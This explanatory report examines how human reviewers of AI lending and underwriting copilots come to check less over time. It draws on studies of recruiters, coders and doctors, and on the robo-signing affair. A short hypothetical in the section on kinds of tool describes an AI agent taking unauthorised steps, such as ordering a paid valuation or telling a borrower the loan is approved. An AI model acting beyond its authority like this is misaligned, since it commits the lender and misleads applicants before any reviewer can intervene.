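# Workflow drift and overreliance on AI copilots in lending and underwriting

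## What lending copilots do and what human review is meant to catch

A lending copilot is an AI tool that prepares or recommends part of a lending decision, which a person then accepts, edits or rejects. Lenders use copilots in underwriting, which means assessing whether to take on a risk and on what terms. The main risk in a loan is that the borrower does not repay. Some copilots score the applicant. Others read tax returns, draft the internal paper used to make the decision, or propose an amount and an interest rate. The reviewer, who may be a loan officer, an underwriter or a credit analyst, has to check that output and makes the final decision. *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that laws and regulators still look for a responsible person in mortgage lending.

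Human review works only if the reviewer notices when the copilot is wrong. Over months of use, reviewers may check less, partly because the tool is usually right, even though the written procedure and the software haven't changed. This gradual departure from the procedure the lender approved is called workflow drift. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule the copilot when it is right.

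### One application, from intake to decision

A hypothetical bakery asks its bank for $250,000 to open a second shop. The request would follow the usual sequence for a business loan. According to TCS, a firm that sells technology to banks, the lender gathers documents, underwrites the loan, settles its structure, pays it out and then monitors it.

At intake, the owner uploads tax returns, bank statements, the lease on the first shop and a list of debts. A copilot can extract the figures from these documents and enter them in a standard form. Univest, a bank in the mid-Atlantic states, uses AI this way for complex tax returns, and its head of mortgage banking told U.S. News, in an article republished by WTOP, that a human still makes the decision. The reviewer's job is to check the extracted figures against the source pages and look for missing documents. Suppose the copilot reports $96,000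 a year of cash available for debt payments. The tax return supports that number, but a reviewer who checks only whether it was copied correctly will miss that $18,000 of it is an insurance payout for a burst pipe, which will not recur.

In underwriting, many lenders divide a business's yearly cash flow by its yearly debt payments to get the debt service coverage ratio, and set a minimum for it, say 1.25. With yearly payments of $75,000, including the new loan, the bakery's ratio is 96,000 / 75,000 = 1.28, which passes. Excluding the payout lowers the ratio to 78,000 / 75,000 = 1.04, which fails. If a scoring model also uses the $96,000 figure, its score will probably be too favourable as well. The reviewer may mistake that score for a second opinion, though both numbers depend on the same misjudged figure. So the reviewer should check what went into the score and whether the applicant resembles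 the past borrowers in the model's training data. A model trained mostly on single-shop businesses is little help in assessing a second shop.

The next step is the credit memo, which describes the borrower, the purpose of the loan, the figures and the risks, and ends with a recommendation. TCS calls it the basis for approving or rejecting the loan. *Emerging Generative AI Use Cases in Credit* (2025), by IACPM, a credit managers' association, and the consultancy McKinsey, draws on interviews from 2024. It reports that several large banks were piloting tools that extract information from documents and write a first draft of the memo. At one bank that automated the drafting, it puts the gain in analysts' productivity at 20% to 60% and the gain in decision speed at about 30%. These figures help explain the tools' appeal, but they don't show how carefully anyone read the drafts.

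The reviewer has to trace each figure and statement in the draft memo back to a document. Finding what the draft leaves out is harder. Suppose a bakery applies for a loan, and the lease on its first shop, the source of all its current income, runs out in fourteen months. If the memo doesn't mention the lease, the recommendation can be unsound even though every sentence in the memo is true, and a reviewer who reads only the memo can't tell.

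The copilot may also recommend terms: seven years, a rate, the ovens as collateral. The reviewer checks these against the bank's lending policy and the file (a seven-year loan is a poor match for a fourteen-month lease). The reviewer can also use soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record in a database, such as the credibility of a business plan. For example, a loan officer who has met the owner and the landlord may have good reason to expect the lease to be renewed. A Census Bureau working paper, *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025), found that banks that use AI more lend significantly more to distant borrowers, about whom they have less soft information. On such loans, the reviewer presumably has less information for checking the copilot's output.

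Lenders differ in how much of this work a person does. According to Cometa's conference slides, human oversight at traditional banks takes place in the credit committee, while at fintech lenders it often occurs only in escalated cases. After 13 workshops with European banks on credit scoring and fraud detection, ECB Banking Supervision (2025) reported that a "human in the loop" remains central to the banks' processes.

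### Kinds of tool and their typical errors

Predictive scores are the oldest kind. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back a large share of American mortgages, have used automated underwriting for more than thirty years, according to the U.S. News article on WTOP. The early systems checked whether an application met set criteria. Fannie Mae added machine-learning models to its tool in January 2026. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) explains that such models learn statistical patterns from past cases with known outcomes.

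The typical error of a predictive score is a wrong risk estimate. One default does not prove an estimate wrong, since about three in a hundred borrowers with a 3% risk should default. A lender can test a scoring model only by comparing predicted with actual defaults across many loans, which is the model validators' job. The reviewer sees one file at a time and can check whether the inputs are right and whether the file contains anything the model could not take into account.

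Generative drafting tools produce text using large models that a few specialised firms train and that most lenders take from outside. A draft may contain a figure that appears in no document (a hallucination) or one that the tool misread, or it may leave out a fact that matters. Institutions that spoke to IACPM and McKinsey named hallucination as an obstacle in tasks that need close to 100% accuracy. They also struggled to validate the models because they could not back-test them, that is, run them on past cases and compare the output with known results. A drafted memo therefore has much less statistical testing behind it than a credit score, so more depends on the reviewer. A misread figure that the reviewer passes may go straight into the decision.

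An agent works towards a goal in several steps. It splits the goal into tasks, calls on other software and adjusts to the results. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance defines agents by this behaviour. The glossary to the European Banking Authority's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) reserves the term for systems that use large language models and act with a high level of autonomy, so two surveys of "agentic AI" may count different things. An agent can make any of the errors above, and it can also take a step without authority. If told to complete the bakery's file, it might order a paid valuation or write to the owner that the loan is approved. A reviewer at the end of the process learns of this too late to prevent it. The lender therefore has to decide beforehand which steps the agent may take alone, and the reviewer has to read the record of its actions as well as the finished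 file.

A single product may combine all of these. The bakery's memo could contain a score from a predictive model, prose from a generative one and documents that an agent fetched. The reviewer needs to know which system produced each part, because each type of output needs different checks.

### Overrides, and the difference between two kinds of drift

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the copilot's recommendation. The reviewer may approve a loan that the copilot would decline, for instance because of soft information, or decline one that it would approve, as the bakery's reviewer might after discovering the insurance payout. Changing the recommended amount, rate or collateral is also an override. Lenders get much more evidence about overrides that approve loans than about those that decline them, because approved loans build up a repayment record. If a reviewer turns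 away a sound borrower, there is no loan to observe, and the lender may never discover the mistake.

To say whether an override was right, a lender needs a standard for "wrong". A sensible one is that a recommendation is wrong if the facts available to the lender at the time, soft information included, called for a different one under its policy, whatever the borrower did later. The override rate is the share of all reviewed recommendations that reviewers override. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they correct. A false override is an override of a recommendation that was right. Invented figures for a lender with 1,000 files a month show how these measures can move apart:

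| | January | September |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers corrected | 30 | 10 |
| False overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 5% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Final decisions that were wrong | 40 | 60 |

The copilot is as accurate in September as in January: 95% of its recommendations are right. There has been no model drift, which is a decline in a model's accuracy as borrowers, data or the economy change. The checking has declined, and a lender that monitors only its model will see nothing amiss. Without any review, the copilot's recommendations would have led to 50 wrong decisions. The reviewers cut that number to 40 in January and raised it to 60 in September, because the false overrides went on while the catches fell away. (The count treats all errors as equally costly, which they are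 not.)

Model drift can also occur when reviewers are as careful as ever. The banks in the ECB Banking Supervision workshops did not let their models keep learning after deployment, and a fixed model can lose accuracy as economic conditions change from those in its training data.

A reviewer can miss an error without being careless. Few people would expect a reviewer to detect a skilful forgery, for example. Overreliance is accepting wrong output that a reasonable check, such as opening the bakery's lease, would have caught. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. A reviewer shows this bias by trusting the $96,000 despite seeing the insurance payout in the tax return, or by never thinking about the lease because the memo omits it.

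In practice, a lender does not know how many of the copilot's recommendations are wrong and has to find them. It can plant known errors in test files and see whether reviewers find them. It can order a blind re-review, in which someone assesses the file again without seeing the copilot's output or the first decision. It can also conduct a look-back, which means re-examining past decisions to find and correct the wrong ones.

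### How many lenders use these tools

Published adoption figures range from 38% to 100%, largely because they come from different questions put to different lenders. The most useful figure for underwriting comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions) between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 54% used AI in credit risk and underwriting. That share includes pilots and projects still in development, which outnumber full deployments for this use. Firms volunteered for the survey and reported on themselves, so the 54% figure may well overstate adoption.

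The same survey gives adoption by kind of tool, again with pilots included:

| | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Classical machine learning | 76% | 73% |
| Generative AI | 69% | 75% |
| Agentic AI | 57% | 45% |

These shares cover every part of the business, from software development to customer service, so they do not measure how many firms use agents on loan files.

Figures for banks alone tend to be higher and vaguer. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI, but its definition covers a broad range of machine-based systems and uses as different as credit scoring and meeting minutes. According to a February 2026 speech from ECB Banking Supervision, more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI "in some form".

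In a US survey of 102 bankers by S&P Global (2026), 69.6% said in August that their organisation had adopted AI or planned to within twelve months, a figure that combines current and planned use. Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* (2026) shows that every community institution surveyed used AI, but 30% used it only ad hoc or through features included in a vendor's software. *AI in mortgages* (Alba, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Stratmor in which 38% of mortgage lenders reported using AI and machine learning in 2024, up from 15% in 2023. Stratmor counted simple software "bots" separately. According to the Census Bureau paper, the share of US banks using AI had already risen from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019, so the growth did not begin with chatbots.

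The evidence on AI memo drafting is weaker than the headline numbers suggest. When IACPM and McKinsey surveyed 33 institutions in December 2024, only about 30% of the North American respondents had deployed a generative tool for credit. A year earlier, 80% of North American risk chiefs had expected to have one by then. The share has probably grown since, but the newer evidence is largely about expectations. In a June 2026 survey by S&P Global, 67% of participants expected AI to make memo drafting significantly faster. None of these figures measure how well people check the output.

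### Insurance underwriting

Most of the evidence on copilots and their reviewers concerns loans, but insurance underwriting follows the same pattern. If the bakery applies for fire cover, a tool may estimate the likely claims, summarise the surveyor's report and suggest a premium, which an underwriter then accepts, changes or rejects. The tool may misread the age of the wiring or leave out an earlier fire, and the underwriter may accept the error, or may refuse a risk that the tool had priced correctly. SME Finance Forum's *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2026) treats credit and insurance underwriting as one use of AI, which includes scoring and collateral valuation in lending and reading unstructured information to predict risks in insurance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance counts the two separately, and 66 firms in its survey reported using AI in insurance risk and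 underwriting, compared with 183 in credit. The definitions of override, catch rate and drift also apply to insurance. Results measured with loan officers may not transfer directly, because an insurance underwriter checks different documents and learns of mistakes through claims, sometimes years later. An insurer should treat those results as a starting point for its own tests.

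## Why individual reviewers check less over time

In the invented lender's figures above, the reviewers' catch rate fell from 60% to 20% while the copilot's accuracy stayed the same. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people watch a system less closely because it has usually worked. Several mechanisms can produce this decline, but most of the research on them covers recruiters, programmers and doctors rather than lending staff. Much of it also measures how people rely on a tool at one moment, not how their reliance changes.

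### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

A simple model of effort explains a good deal. A reviewer checks a file when

perceived chance of an error × personal benefit of catching it > cost of checking.

Suppose the reviewer needs 15 minutes to trace the bakery's cash figure back to its source and open the lease, and would spend 200 minutes to avoid passing a bad file. The check is worth her time only if she thinks the copilot is wrong in more than 7.5% of files (15 divided by 200). If she thinks it is wrong in 10%, the check is worth 20 minutes to her and she does it, but if she thinks it is wrong in 4%, the check is worth 8 minutes and she skips it.

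The formula counts only the benefit to the reviewer. If a bad loan to the bakery would cost the bank $100,000, a 15-minute check saves the bank $4,000 on average, even at a 4% error rate. A reviewer who misses the error may face only an awkward conversation two years later, so skipping the check can be reasonable for her even when it is bad for the bank. To keep her checking, the bank has to make catching an error worth more than 150 minutes of her time at a 10% error rate, and more than 375 minutes at 4%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that also finds that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

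Few reviewers make this calculation consciously, but people who use AI agents describe something close to it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some chose to check less, while others realised only afterwards that they had been checking less, so a manager can't rely on asking reviewers whether they still check.

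The formula also assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only half, the benefit of checking halves too, and the reviewer has even less reason to check.

### How a better tool can leave more errors

Take a tool that is wrong in 10% of files and reviewers who catch 80% of its errors. Of 1,000 files, 100 start out wrong, the reviewers correct 80, and 20 stay wrong, or 2%. The lender then buys a better tool that is wrong in only 4% of files. The reviewers relax and catch 30% of its errors. Now 40 files start out wrong, the reviewers correct 12, and 28 stay wrong, or 2.8%. The better tool would have matched the old result if the catch rate had stayed at 50% or more. (The sums leave out false overrides.)

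These catch rates are assumptions. The best-known attempt to test whether people really become that much less careful is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper about recruiters who screen job applicants with AI help.

Dell'Acqua begins with a formal version of the effort model. A tool sends a signal about a candidate, and the recruiter uses it to estimate the probability that the candidate is qualified. Making an effort guarantees the right decision but costs C, expressed as a fraction of the value of being right. The recruiter makes the effort only if the estimated probability lies between C and 1 − C, that is, if the chance of error from simply following the tool is greater than C. Setting C at 0.1 and assuming that half of all candidates are qualified, his formulas give these results:

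| Accuracy of the tool alone | Candidates the recruiter examines | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

In Dell'Acqua's model, errors rise as the tool improves because reviewers make less effort, then fall once the tool is so good that the lost effort hardly matters. The zero in the first row assumes that a reviewer who makes the effort is never wrong. Dell'Acqua says that errors would still rise and then fall with fallible recruiters. The same assumption makes distrust of the tool harmless in his model, because distrust can only prompt a useful check, but real reviewers who distrust a tool also overrule it when it is right.

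### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their normal hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each screened 44 resumes for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He had built the resumes from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answer for each. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect tool, one that was about 85% accurate, one that was about 75% accurate, or no tool, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. They judged four resumes alone and eight with the tool, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32, which they judged without feedback. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

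The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for the recruiters who had no tool:

| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 50% longer on each resume than those with the stronger one, although they didn't click on significantly more of its sections. The evidence on accuracy is less certain, since the two groups differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's main claim, that the weaker tool led to better assessments, depends on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. The difference on that scale is borderline (p of 0.05 to 0.06).

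The table also shows that recruiters often rejected correct recommendations, so "falling asleep" describes only part of what happened. Recruiters with the perfect tool knew that it was almost always right but still rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Those with the 85% tool would have done better to follow it every time. They rejected about 26 recommendations in every 100, and a rough calculation from the averages suggests that about 8 of those rejections corrected an error and 18 introduced one. Experienced recruiters gained most from the weaker tool and did worse than novices with the perfect one, apparently because they were more willing to rely on their own judgment.

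Dell'Acqua found evidence that people who know their tool is good put in less effort from the start. His experiment does not show attention declining gradually. It lasted about an hour, and the tools' effects on accuracy barely changed between the first 16 and the last 16 of the final 32 resumes.

Later experiments have found both faults. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), worry about their image made participants 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow AI recommendations that they knew to be 85% accurate, and the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. For a lender, then, a low override rate and a high one can both be bad signs. The later discussion of which files need review covers false overrides by loan officers.

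### Learned trust and missing feedback

Dell'Acqua told the recruiters in his study how accurate their tools were. A loan reviewer usually has to judge accuracy from experience, which makes the tool seem more reliable than it is.

Each file that turns out fine lowers a reviewer's estimate of the chance of error. A tool that is wrong in 4% of files will still get 20 in a row right 44% of the time, and 50 in a row 13% of the time. Such runs are not unusual, but they feel like proof that the tool is reliable. Once her estimate falls below the tipping point, she checks less and notices fewer of the errors that do occur, which lowers her estimate further. In the earlier example, reviewers who caught 80% of errors when the tool was wrong in 10% of files saw errors in 8% of files. Those who caught 30% when it was wrong in 4% saw errors in 1.2%. The tool's error rate had fallen by a factor of 2.5,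 but the rate reviewers saw had fallen by a factor of nearly 7.

Some evidence suggests that people's impressions of AI change with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over repeated sessions rated it as more competent and more useful each time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year, and their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, though only 41% gave a higher rating at the end than at the start. Both their favourable and unfavourable attitudes to AI weakened over the same period, so people can apparently come to depend on a tool without liking it more. Both studies rely on self-reports, and neither measured whether users let more errors through.

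Visible failures normally correct misplaced trust. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it" and led to more checking. Reviewers in lending see few such failures. A declined applicant leaves no repayment record, so nothing corrects a reviewer who agrees with a wrong recommendation to decline. Even if another lender makes the loan and is repaid, the reviewer is unlikely to hear of it.

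Loan defaults give reviewers only weak evidence of a copilot's wrong approvals. Suppose the copilot recommends approving 700 of 1,000 applications, and 30 of those recommendations are wrong. If one in five of the unsound loans defaults within two years, there will be 6 defaults from that group. If 3% of the 670 sound loans also default, they will add about 20 more. A reviewer who heard about all 26 would find that about three in four came from loans that had been reasonable to make. At many lenders a different team handles bad loans, so she would hear about none of them. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment learned the truth about their first 12 candidates within seconds because he had the test scores, but no lender has a comparable answer key for applicants.

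### Errors too rare to notice

In the effort model, a missed error is the result of a choice, but people also miss things they are trying to find, and more often when those things are rare. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed it more often when few of the images contained one. The usual explanation is that after many images without a target, searchers give up sooner on each image and come to expect that they will find nothing.

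*Flow-by-Flow* applies this to AI. As a tool improves, its remaining errors become rarer, so inspectors miss a larger share of them, and verifying very accurate output can cost more than verifying mediocre output. A reviewer with 15 files a day sees an error or two every day at a 10% error rate, but only one about every seven working days at 1%. She could open each document conscientiously and still read past the insurance payout in the bakery's tax return, because the previous 80 returns contained nothing like it.

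The comparison with visual search has limits. A loan reviewer probably has a harder task than a baggage screener, who knows what a knife looks like, because she must look for many different problems, including things missing from the file. On the other hand, she can read slowly and use a checklist, and much of what she checks is arithmetic, where discrepancies are obvious once she looks. The size of the effect in image searches is therefore a poor guide to its size in credit files, though its direction seems more likely to carry over.

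Incentives alone will not fix this. A bonus for catching errors raises the benefit side of the effort formula, but errors remain just as rare. Planting errors makes them more frequent, which is one reason lenders might use planted errors for practice as well as testing.

### Starting from the copilot's answer

A reviewer who opens the bakery's file and reads "Approve, $250,000, ratio 1.28" before she sees the tax return will tend to adjust too little from the figure she was given, a habit psychologists call anchoring. A first draft also narrows her attention to the topics it covers. She reads the documents to see whether they support the draft, so nothing prompts her to check the lease, which the draft leaves out.

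Some of the evidence comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which compared how well people answered questions with and without seeing a model's suggestions. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not, even though a human opinion should have been most valuable on these questions.

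Showing reviewers the reasoning behind an answer does not necessarily help them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. They missed small errors with large consequences when they read a detailed log of the agent's steps. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy barely changed. A credit memo with an explanation under each figure could similarly make an underwriter more confident without making their review much more accurate.

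Anchoring explains why reviewers miss errors, but it can be at full strength on the first day, so it doesn't by itself explain why they check less over time. It explains a decline only in combination with another change, such as reviewers no longer forming their own view of a file before reading the recommendation. Lenders can address this when they design the review step by changing the order in which the screen presents the file.

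### Losing the skill to check

An underwriter who once rebuilt cash flows from tax returns by hand may do it more slowly and less well after a year of reading extracted figures. In the effort formula, this raises the effort a check takes and lowers its chance of success, and both changes make her more likely to accept the recommendation.

The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen in real time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software, before and after it was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found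 one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after statistical adjustment.

According to the review, the study is limited because it was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, in one country, over a short period. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the results.

A larger trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before the software was introduced, while it was available, and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

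| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better, about what chance would produce. The trial has its own weaknesses. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did very few procedures in the last phase (one did 14).

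The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still used the software on some patients but not others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may come from switching back and forth, and may fade once doctors stop using the tool. If so, the Polish arrangement is more worrying for lenders because it resembles their own. Their reviewers use the copilot on most files and must work without it when it is down or when an unusual case falls outside its scope.

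A month-long chatbot experiment offers similar evidence. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed those items with the chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by about 21 points while they were using the chatbot. On the new items that followed, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. On the items they judged before using the chatbot in each session, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could have been chance.

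The participants seem to have recovered between sessions, and Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue caused the decline. Everyone used the chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show how people would have done over the same month without it. Accuracy on real news held steady, and almost all of the decline came from people accepting fake news. A loan reviewer with the same pattern would keep approving good files but let more bad ones through.

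### Evidence that checking declines in the same people

To show that reviewers check less over time, a study has to follow the same people. The closest match to loan review comes from software, where programmers approve or reject code changes before they take effect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews that 400 people made of AI-written code changes over seven months, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

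Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate for AI-written code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments per review fell by 22%, although the proposed changes had not become smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects went down, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Over time, 52% of reviewers approved more and 28% approved less.

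Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds fewer problems also has less to comment on, which weakens the argument. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. The AI tools received updates during those months, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. In lending terms, the override rate fell, but the catch rate is unknown.

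The rest of the evidence from programmers has the same gap. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that acceptance of AI-generated code at one company rose from 4.7% to 38% in six months. The paper interprets this as a sign of quality, but the number of users also grew from 10 to 250, so much of the rise may reflect new users rather than changed habits. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. One participant reported being much more cautious and doing more fact-checking six months earlier, while others said that verification was taking up more and more of their time. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that code deletions increased by about 102 a month among developers who used AI and by about 8 a month among those who did not. The AI users may have been correcting the AI's mistakes more diligently, or just producing more code to delete.

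In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, while confidence in being able to prove an answer correct declined on harder problems. The study can't show that any individual came to check less, because the three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, people joined and left between surveys, and there was no comparison group.

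Fatigue can look like a long-term decline in checking if a study measures people late in the day. One participant in *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), an experiment on AI in learning, described starting to believe the AI without checking when tired and short of time. A night's sleep might undo the effect of fatigue, but it wouldn't reduce trust built up over months.

Overreliance is much better established than its growth over time. In experiments with known right answers, people accept wrong output and put less effort into checking a tool they know to be good. The evidence for growth consists of one fairly large study of behaviour that did not measure errors, a chatbot experiment without a comparison group, and self-reports. Growth is plausible, and the learned-trust argument gives a reason to expect it, but the evidence does not establish a rate at which a reviewer's attention declines.

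None of the people in these studies was reviewing loans. Only one of the mechanisms described here, the lack of repayment records for declined applicants, follows directly from how lending works. The others are extrapolated from other kinds of work, and underwriters differ from the people studied in ways that could make the effects stronger or weaker. Underwriters have professional training, sign their names to decisions, and may spend hours on a single file, while Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 20 seconds. They also stay in the job for years, far longer than any of these studies lasted. To find out whether its own reviewers are becoming less careful, a lender needs to measure the share of errors they catch at two points in time, on files where it already knows the right answer.

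## How workloads, targets and procedures weaken review

Lenders decide how many files to give reviewers, what to pay them for and which loans the copilot handles. These choices can weaken review across a whole team, even when reviewers are attentive and want to check every file. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from lending, though much of it predates AI copilots.

### When saved time becomes a higher quota

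Suppose a reviewer works 420 minutes a day. Before the copilot, each small-business file took her 42 minutes, 21 for copying figures and drafting the memo and 21 for checking, so she finished 10 files a day. Once the copilot does the copying and drafting, she can finish 20 files and still spend 21 minutes checking each one. If management then raises the quota to 60 files, she has only 7 minutes for each, and the increase from 20 to 60 comes entirely from shorter checks.

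For a file like the bakery's, the 21 minutes might divide as follows:

| Task | Minutes | Fits into 7 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the draft memo and recommendation | 3 | Yes |
| Compare the proposed terms with lending policy | 1 | Yes |
| Record the decision and the reasons for it | 2 | Yes |
| Trace the cash figure to the tax return and look for one-off income | 9 | No |
| Open the lease and compare it with the length of the loan | 6 | No |

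The reviewer no longer has time for the two tasks that would reveal the insurance payout and the expiring lease. The remaining tasks take 6 minutes and require none of the borrower's documents. The finished file looks the same whether or not the two tasks are done, with a memo, a policy check and a recorded reason.

She could also do the short tasks on every file and the full check on some. At 60 files a day, the short tasks take 360 minutes, which leaves time for the full check on 4 files. At 40 files she can fully check 12, and at 30 she can fully check 16, which still leaves almost half without a full check. In the effort model described earlier, the quota makes checking more burdensome, since 15 minutes spent on one file puts her behind on the others.

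The minutes here are hypothetical, and a good copilot may also shorten the checks, for instance by linking each figure to its source page. A lender can time the full check with the tool before setting the quota. Many can still do this, since McNamara (2026), in *Mortgage lenders slow to deploy AI, despite being a priority*, reports that more than 80% of lenders are evaluating AI tools but only 17% use them in live production.

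Vendors advertise higher throughput. A press release from the software firm Friday Harbor, Send2Press' *NewFed Mortgage leverages Friday Harbor to boost fulfillment productivity by 35%* (2026), claims that underwriters at one US lender review 35% more loans with its tool. If their hours stayed the same, each review now takes about 26% less time. Some of that saving may be harmless, because the tool looks for missing documents before a file reaches the underwriter. The release gives no figures on errors, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from less checking.

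Paying loan officers by volume can loosen lending standards even without AI. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a lender moved loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Originations rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15% and default rates by 28%. A lender that introduces a volume bonus along with a copilot could see a similar rise in defaults and wrongly blame the tool or its reviewers' trust in it.

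### How skipping a check becomes normal

A reviewer who skips reading the lease on a busy day will usually miss nothing important, because most leases contain no surprises. She skips it again, her colleagues do the same, and after some months reading the lease seems fussy. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance, where a team stops expecting anyone to do a check that the written procedure still requires.

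The best-documented case of unread paperwork in lending is the American "robo-signing" affair of 2010, in which staff at large mortgage servicers, the firms that collect loan payments, signed affidavits without reading them. These were sworn statements about who held the mortgage and what the borrower owed. Lenders often file them in the US states where they have to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying, and judges routinely decide on the papers without a trial.

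Some signers at Wells Fargo admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, according to the US housing department's inspector general (*Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review*, 2012). At that rate, a 420-minute day allows 42 seconds for each document. Most signers checked only that their own name was typed correctly. When they told senior managers they could not handle the workload, management cut the turnaround time from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours.

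One middle manager at the bank planned a two-week trial to measure how long proper checking would take and show how many people it needed. Her staff would read and verify each affidavit before signing it. Within days, upper management noticed the backlog and told her to stop the trial and go back to signing unread documents.

The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) quotes performance reviews that compared employees with a standard of 49 affidavits an hour, or one every 73 seconds. The bank's incomplete records show the number of signed documents rising from 4,000 in November 2009 to more than 64,000 in April 2010. One manager, who signed almost 47,000 documents in two years, agreed under oath that signing affidavits without reading them was standard industry practice.

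The practice could last because the documents were mostly right about the main point. The Federal Reserve and three other agencies examined 14 servicers in late 2010 and found that borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their payments. Where the amounts in affidavits differed from the servicers' records, the difference was typically less than $500. Examiners also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or been approved for a trial loan modification. They had read only about 2,800 files and could not estimate how many such cases there were. When a copilot is usually right, careless review of its output can go unnoticed in the same way.

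In February 2012 the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a proposed $25 billion settlement with five servicers, including both banks. From January 2013, 15 servicers reached further agreements with regulators, worth about $3.9 billion in cash and $6.1 billion in other help for borrowers, according to the Federal Reserve. These sums covered a range of foreclosure and servicing failures, not only the unread signatures.

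Robo-signing is an imperfect precedent for copilots. The signers were swearing to facts about existing loans, not judging whether to lend. Many knew they weren't checking, as did their managers, whereas a reviewer with a copilot may believe that she still checks. The official reviews also don't establish when staff stopped reading the documents, or whether they had ever read them. The affair is good evidence that production pressure can keep people from checking for years, but weaker evidence that checking declines gradually.

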